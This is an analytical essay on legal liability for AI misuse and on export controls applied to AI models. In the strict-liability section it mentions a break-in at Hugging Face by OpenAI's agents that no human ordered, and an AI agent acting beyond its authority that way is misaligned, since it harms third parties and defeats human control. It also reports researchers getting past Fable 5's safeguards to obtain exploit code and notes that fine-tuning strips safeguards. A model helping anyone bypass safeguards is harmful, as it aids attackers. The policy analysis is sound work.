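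A claimant must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. API logs may show which model a criminal used, but there may be no record if he downloaded the weights. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to publish the weights, which is riskier. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a court can find that publishing the weights was careless. Judges also tend to accept weaker evidence of causation when the carelessness is obvious.

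### Component parts

In the 19th century, people injured by a product could usually sue only the seller they had a contract with. As Lawfare recounts, *MacPherson v. Buick* ended that restriction in the early 20th century by making manufacturers answerable for carelessness towards people who had never dealt with them. A wheel on MacPherson's car had collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company but could have found the fault by inspecting it. The company in case 3 is in much the same position as Buick, because it built someone else's model into its app without checking the model.

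A component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into a product and this made the product defective. Otherwise the supplier is usually not liable. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's highest court rejected a claim against the makers of valves and pumps for warships, because the asbestos that harmed a sailor came from other companies' products. The judges doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the hazards of everything people might use with its parts.

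Ramakrishnan applies similar reasoning to a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. The university may be liable to a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis, but the developer shouldn't be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. The patient in case 3 has a better argument against the developer, because ordinary fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguard. He could say the original model was defective, like a valve that leaks when a plumber fits it normally.

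American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, although the judge in *Garcia* allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot app. Ramakrishnan thinks that even if AI models are products, many releases of open weights would fall outside product liability because they involve no commercial sale or distribution. Negligence law would still cover them.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

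American law holds people who blast with dynamite strictly liable, meaning they must pay for the damage even if they weren't at fault, because blasting can throw debris onto a neighbour's house even when everyone takes care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category because it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that no safeguard can fully remove. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the whole loss from either. Under strict liability, judges and juries wouldn't have to work out what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research, and AI companies would have a stronger incentive to improve their safeguards.

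Porcaro's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which no human criminal ordered. He also expects someone to try the argument after a scam that relies on a hosted model. He admits it might fail, because courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage rather than the loss of money or data.

Judges have also generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. They reason that the danger of a gun comes from its use rather than its sale. Under the Third Restatement, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan expects models with dangerous abilities to become widespread, which would make that label harder to apply.

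Ramakrishnan's main objection is over-deterrence, which could affect how a model answers as well as whether its developer releases it. Suppose people ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine. The developer earns little from each person the answer helps, but under strict liability it would have to pay whenever someone used the answer to take an overdose. It would therefore train the model to refuse too often. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that governments subsidise beneficial AI instead. Ramakrishnan replies that even a generously subsidised developer would save money by refusing risky questions. This reply is convincing for questions about medicine, but less so for a model's ability to design new pathogens, because few honest users would miss that ability.

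Strict liability might not help potential victims much either. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that it could raise what they pay to insure themselves against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act gives each party in the supply chain its own duties. The provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, must document the model and give companies that build on it the information they need. Most of these documentation duties don't apply to open-weight models released under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Once the rules on high-risk systems apply, deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions and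 assign people to oversee those systems. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system will take over the provider's duties.

A fine-tuner can also become the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a fine-tuner would become a provider by using more than 10²⁴. Its duties would cover only its own modification. Most fine-tuning uses far less than that threshold, so people like the hobbyist in case 3 avoid a lot of paperwork. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because a fine-tuner can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power.

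Williams and colleagues therefore expect that regulators will need to make the original developers reduce the risks from later modification. The researchers would add duties for fine-tuners only where they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems sensible for safeguards that a developer can strengthen, but no duty on the developer will stop a determined fine-tuner from removing them.

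The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation, which the AI Act does not. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. They must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless.

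If case 3 happened in the EU, the Directive would probably treat the parties as follows.

| Party | Likely position |
|---|---|
| The company | Liable as the app's manufacturer, even for defects in free software it built in |
| The hobbyist | Exempt, because he supplied free and open-source software outside any commercial activity |
| The developer | Liable if it supplied a defective component commercially, but not if the defect arose only from the later fine-tuning |

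If the hobbyist had sold his derivative, he would probably count as a manufacturer, because he had substantially modified the model. The developer's position is the least certain, because it may give its weights away to win customers for its paid services, and a court would then have to decide whether the release was commercial.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that someone else's act also contributed to the harm. This makes it much less useful for a developer to argue that someone else freely chose to misuse the model, but only once a claimant has proved a defect. In case 1, a court might well find no defect, on the grounds that people aren't entitled to expect an image model to withstand a determined abuser.

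### Proposals in the United States

American politicians disagree about whether developers should be held responsible for what their users do. In March 2026 the White House recommended that states should not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, objects that a developer's conduct is hard to separate from its users' conduct, because a chatbot's output depends on both its design and what the user types. If a state required developers to monitor for misuse, a developer could argue that the state was punishing it for what its users did. Senator Cynthia Lummis had already introduced a bill to shield developers from some civil lawsuits if they published their models' design specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025).

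The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let individuals and attorneys general sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a similar bill for states. It would treat developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers unless someone else had substantially altered the model.

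On 29 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that at a hearing the next day he summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". That would be strict liability, but his bill would require recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. The law professor Paul Ohm urged the senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Most of the other Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China.

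Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, that Hawley and a Democrat, Chris Murphy, had introduced the legislation. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). These are all still proposals, and the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

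### How much liability is best

*Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which increasing developers' liability can lead to more harm and still leave people better off overall. In the model, AI providers sell the same service to honest businesses, to attackers and to people defending themselves against attacks.

Liability raises the price, so attackers and defenders both put fewer resources into the contest. Attacks still succeed as often as before, as long as the target still defends itself. A target that expects compensation, however, defends itself less, and attackers profit more.

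Harm can rise while people become better off overall. Suppose attacks do £100 of harm, and attackers and defenders spend £80 between them, for a total cost of £180. If liability raises the harm to £110 but cuts the spending to £50, the total falls to £160.

Full liability can go too far because it weakens defence and because higher prices drive away honest businesses. Gans finds that with a single provider and fixed access for cybersecurity, partial liability may be best, but full liability never is, provided the service is worth offering at all. Safeguards that leave honest uses intact change the result. Under strong competition, society does best if every provider uses them, but each is tempted to remove its own unless liability is high enough. A law requiring every provider to use them makes liability unnecessary, which is an argument for direct rules like the AI Act's.

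*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a release that gives defenders access before attackers. In one version of the model, full liability is best if the defenders' head start is long enough.

These results fit hacking much better than they fit case 1. Compensation can hardly make the people in the stranger's images careless, because they had little means of protecting themselves anyway. A developer that gives its weights away also has no price to raise. Gans's reasons for favoring less than full liability are therefore weaker in case 1, though over-deterrence is still a concern.

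### Complicity or cost

Gans chooses the level of liability by its effects, so what a developer owes might not reflect whether it did anything wrong. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, similarly proposes no-fault liability for physical harm, partly because AI companies are well placed to avoid such harm cheaply. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could ask a court to dismiss a claim if the developer was available and solvent, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. A developer's solvency affects whether a victim gets paid, but not how much the developer is to blame.

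*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that a provider might easily pass its liability on to the companies that use its model by charging them higher fees. It can't pass on blame this way. Strict liability therefore allocates cost, and a careful developer that pays under it has not been complicit in the harm.

Negligence is closer to complicity, because it depends on what the developer could have foreseen and prevented. The reasons for calling the developer in case 1 mildly complicit would also support calling it negligent. Ramakrishnan thinks tort law is centrally about justice between the person who caused an injury and the person who suffered it, though preventing harm may matter far more for risks as large as a biological catastrophe. But compensation depends on the size of the loss, so a developer that was only slightly careless can owe a very large sum. Negligence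 also doesn't require a principal wrongdoer, so it fits case 3, where nobody set out to do wrong, better than complicity does.

The AI Act's duties are further from complicity, which requires that someone else commit a wrong. A developer that skips a required test breaks the law even if nobody ever misuses its model.

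## How arms-export law deals with the buyer's later use

Under the AI Act, a developer may have to test and document its model, but it can then supply the model to almost anyone. A missile manufacturer, by contrast, needs its government's permission to sell abroad, and the government decides largely on the basis of what the buyer is likely to do with the missiles. Rules like this are called end-use controls. They make a supply lawful or unlawful depending on who will use the item and for what, and a seller can break them even if nobody is hurt.

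### From application to suspension

Suppose a company wants to sell twenty armoured vehicles to a foreign police force. It applies to its own government for an export licence, stating what it is selling, how many, to whom and why. The buyer signs an end-user certificate, which names the final user and usually includes a promise not to pass the vehicles on without the exporting government's consent. Officials then assess the risk, using diplomatic reports, intelligence and the police force's record. They may refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as requiring the company to remove the gun mounts or deliver the vehicles in batches.

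The government can still act after the first delivery. Its embassy may send someone to count the vehicles. If the police have used them against peaceful protesters, ministers can suspend the licence and stop any vehicles that haven't left yet, but they can't recall those already delivered.

An end-user certificate works only if the buyer keeps its promise. In 2012, Swiss-made hand grenades turned up in the Syrian civil war. Switzerland had sold them years earlier to the United Arab Emirates, which had promised not to re-export them but gave some to Jordan. The Swiss government then began requiring some buyers to accept inspections.

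### What a government must know

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which more than 110 countries have joined, limits the arms transfers a government may authorise. Article 6(3) forbids a transfer if the government knows, when authorising it, that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks on civilians. The ban applies however much the transfer would benefit the exporter or its allies.

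Governments seldom know this in advance. Where Article 6 doesn't forbid a transfer, Article 7 requires the exporting government to assess whether the weapons would help or harm peace and security, and whether someone could use them to commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The government must consider measures that would reduce the danger, and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty doesn't define that phrase. Switzerland takes it to mean that the harm is more likely than not, and New Zealand that the risk is substantial. If officials think there is a 30% chance that the police will fire on protesters from the armoured vehicles, New Zealand's reading would probably rule out the sale, but Switzerland's would not.

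The idea of complicity deals badly with people who, like the owner of the gun shop, expect some killings but don't know of any particular one. Article 7 requires officials in that position to act on the risk.

A government that approves an arms sale may also share responsibility for what the buyer does with the weapons. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual test in Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility (2001). A state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. This wording suggests that knowledge is enough, but the Commission's commentary adds that the state must have given the aid "with a view to facilitating" the wrong. International lawyers therefore disagree about whether a state is responsible if it knows about the wrong but is indifferent to it,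 much as Hand and Parker disagreed about suppliers in the cases of the counterfeit notes and stolen silver.

In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia was not complicit in the genocide at Srebrenica, although it had long supplied the Bosnian Serb army with weapons and money. Bosnia hadn't proved that Serbia kept helping once it clearly knew that genocide was coming or under way. But the court held that Serbia had broken a separate duty to try to prevent genocide. For that breach, it was enough that Serbia should have known of a serious risk. Similarly, an API developer that never reads its logs could know too little to be complicit in misuse but still fail in a duty to check for it.

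In *Arming the Outlaws* (2019), the political philosopher James Christensen considers the argument that oppressive states can have legitimate security interests, since their citizens may be even worse off if a foreign army invades. This argument supports selling some weapons more than others. Anti-aircraft missiles do little to help a regime control its own cities, whereas Barry's dictatorial regime presumably wanted arms that would help it do so. An AI developer can't always make this distinction, because a model that helps a ministry find flaws in its own computers can also help it break into a dissident's.

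### Goods with peaceful uses

In this respect a general-purpose model is more like a machine tool or an industrial chemical than a missile. Governments call such goods dual-use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls them under the Export Administration Regulations. Many items are on a control list, but Part 744 of the regulations can require a licence for almost anything, even an ordinary pump, if the exporter knows the buyer will use it to make chemical weapons.

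Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that a company consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning more. BIS tells exporters, "Do not self-blind." The gun trader would therefore not protect herself by stopping her buyer from talking.

This is much stricter than the American law on accomplices. Cox could keep serving subscribers it knew to be pirates because it didn't intend the piracy, but the pump exporter breaks the law even if it doesn't care what the buyer does with the pumps. Part of the difference is that chemical weapons are far worse than pirated music. The exporter can also easily avoid breaking the law by applying for a licence and letting officials decide.

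But the test applies to one transaction at a time, so a developer that is certain only that one customer in 10,000 will commit a crime doesn't have knowledge about any particular customer. If Part 744 covered harassment, it would therefore apply more easily to the developer in case 2 than to the developer in case 1.

BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that a sale needs a licence, after which the company can't plead ignorance. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, and the government doesn't publish them.

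### Parts for a shared pool

End-use control is much harder when a supplier doesn't deal with the final user. Companies in several countries make parts for the F-35 fighter jet, and many go into a shared pool that serves every air force flying the plane, including Israel's.

In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 licences for arms exports to Israel because it had found a clear risk that Israel might use the equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law. But it kept licensing F-35 parts unless they were going directly to Israel, so Israel could still receive British parts through the shared international pool. Ministers accepted that these parts carried the same risk, but argued that Britain couldn't withhold them from Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 fleet and so endangering international peace and security.

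The Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq challenged this exception, and the High Court rejected its case in June 2025. The judges thought that ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide whether Britain should withdraw from a multinational defence programme, so their ruling doesn't show that the ministers were right.

If one part in 25 goes to Israel, a factory that makes 500 parts can expect 20 to end up there. It never sees the orders, so it can't tell which parts those are, and would have to withhold all 500 to be sure of stopping those 20. The gun shop had the same difficulty. But whoever runs the pool knows which country has ordered each part, and could refuse individual orders.

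A warehouse at Woensdrecht in the Netherlands holds American-owned F-35 parts and ships them to several countries. Oxfam Novib and two other groups sued over the shipments to Israel, and in February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague gave the Dutch government seven days to stop them. The government had relied on a general licence from 2016, which it thought it had no duty to reassess. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the appeal judges should not have reassessed the licence themselves. It gave the minister six weeks to do so and left the ban in place in the meantime.

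In July 2024 another Dutch court refused to extend the ban to parts shipped to the United States, from where they could still reach Israel.

An API provider resembles the Dutch warehouse because it knows which account receives each answer. It also has the same reason to reconsider an earlier approval when it learns something new about the customer. A developer that publishes weights is in a weaker position than the British factories, because nobody controls who receives them.

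### The rule on model weights

The Biden administration tried to bring AI models into this system in January 2025, days before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and BIS would refuse applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). One exception, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, let companies based in the most trusted countries store such weights in much of the world if their data centres were secure enough.

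The rule exempted published weights, and so rewarded developers for giving up control of them. A developer might need a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to post them online for everybody. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, links the exemption to the fact that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. That is a good reason not to license each download, but officials could still have reviewed a model before its developer published it.

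The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's watchdog, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Two other accounts treat it as already rescinded. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025.

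BIS formally rescinded the licensing rule for model weights on 19 November 2026, after 22 months, and stated in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had never been enforced. BIS also removed the control-list entry for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

During that time the Commerce Department restricted two AI models by letter instead. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and its more restricted public version, Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

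On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", described the technique as making a cyber weapon operable and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, an official told Politico that the order was a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us". Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

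Anthropic replied that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code. This no-difference argument is more convincing against an export control than against blame, because controlling one model achieves little if several others can do the same. But Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, with a lot of money at stake, and they covered only what Amazon's researchers had found.

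The dispute ended in negotiation, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce". On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and quick warnings about serious misuse.

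The order also affected the voluntary government review of powerful models before release, which an executive order of 2 June had set up. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the review as "not-so 'voluntary'", because the government could threaten any developer with immediate export controls.

### Whether access is an export

The settlement left open whether the order was lawful. American export law covers sending controlled technology abroad. It also covers releasing that technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But API access doesn't give anyone the model's weights.

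The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this isn't a release. BIS explained in 2016 that someone who sees an item briefly hasn't necessarily received the technology, and that potential access isn't a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry has relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law didn't already cover it.

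The government might answer by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival gets some of the technology without seeing the weights. The essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code people can laboriously reconstruct from the finished program. The regulations still don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, who train nothing, but less so for a foreign laboratory that sends millions of questions to copy the model.

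Another legal weakness of the order was that it relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet covered every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. The order was hardly an end-use control, because it applied to foreigners regardless of use.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* takes a narrower approach, treating some of a model's answers as exports. A plan for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether it comes from an engineer or a chatbot. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about military equipment. Each model gave information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled, though nobody tested its accuracy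 by building anything.

On this view, the company that runs the model is the exporter. Civil penalties for export violations don't depend on fault, so the company could be liable without being complicit, for example if a user tricked the model into answering.

### How far the comparison holds

Arms licensing depends on a known buyer, countable goods and a government that shares the decision. The two main ways of supplying a model meet these conditions to different degrees.

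| Step in an arms export | API access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the buyer | Possible, though many sign-up checks are weak | Not possible for most downloads |
| Get a promise about use | Usage policy and questions at sign-up | Licence terms that are hard to enforce |
| Assess the risk | Before release, and again for each risky customer | Once, before publication |
| Set conditions | Filters and limits for each customer | Only what the developer builds into the model |
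| Check later use | Continuously, through the logs | Only where people share derivatives or report misuse |
| Suspend supply | At any time | Only for future versions and hosted copies |

An API provider can check later use better than most arms exporters can. An inspector may count vehicles at a barracks once a year, while the provider has a record of each request. The provider is weaker at vetting customers before giving them access, because it may have millions of users and know little more about them than a card number. The final user may also be someone other than the customer, as with the children who talked to the toy bear.

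The provider also can't apply for a licence for each answer. Just Security notes that deciding whether one piece of information is controlled can take an expert hours, and that the result depends on the recipient's nationality. If each check took one hour, a million answers a day would require 125,000 experts working eight-hour days. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says that export law developed around single transfers between known parties, not a service that anyone can use at any time.

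Licensing works much better for a few dangerous capabilities. When the government approved named organisations to use Mythos 5 to defend critical infrastructure, the arrangement closely resembled an arms licence, with known users and a stated purpose. A developer could do something similar without the government by requiring proof of identity and a signed statement of use from anyone who wants its strongest hacking tools. These requirements would make little sense for ordinary uses, such as help with a cover letter.

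Export law's rules based on nationality don't transfer well to AI. The harassment firm in case 2 might be in the same city as the developer and the victims, and a rule about foreigners wouldn't apply to it. Part 744's standard of knowledge is useful to the developer if applied to any customer. A developer whose classifier has flagged an account for threats to named people is aware of a high probability of harassment, and shouldn't have to wait for certainty before investigating or suspending the account.

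A government's approval also excuses a developer less than it might seem to. Officials' assessments have some value, since they may have intelligence that the developer lacks. But the British government went on licensing F-35 parts after accepting a clear risk of serious violations. A licence can mean that officials think the harm is worth risking, perhaps for the sake of alliances or jobs. A developer that has read a customer's threats is just as complicit if an official has approved the customer's account. Reddie worries about the opposite problem, that governments will leave companies to watch users and judge their intentions, even though the companies' commercial incentives may conflict with the public interest.

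### Control before and after publication

The steps after delivery hardly apply to published weights, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The download stage is an unpromising chokepoint. According to an article in Just Security on open models, checking each downloader's identity would destroy "the core of open access" and probably do little to reduce foreign risks.

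A government could instead act before publication. China proposed new export controls on AI in 2026, and the Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing isn't stopping the release of open models but is making clear that it can. It could stop only models that its companies haven't yet published. In the United States, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but sees no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. That is the better policy, because review before release is most useful when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

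Computer chips are another point of control because governments can count them. The rule that ended the controls on weights in November 2026 also created an end-use control on advanced chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also directly covers later changes of use, which most arms licences don't. If a data centre starts serving such customers after the sale, its operator must get a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export.

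The control also applies to any foreign-made product that contains the chip. A similar rule for AI might make a fine-tuner responsible for checking a derivative, whatever the original developer had promised. It would be hard to enforce against a hobbyist, but it could work for the company in case 3 because it has a name and an address and sells an app.

The chip rule applies only above the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, so it would not affect the stranger in case 1, who can fine-tune an image model on one graphics card. For a model like that, the developer's decision whether to publish is the only chance to stop the weights from spreading. A developer can reasonably make that decision the way Article 7 prescribes, with or without officials, by estimating the risk, reducing it and keeping the weights private if too much remains.
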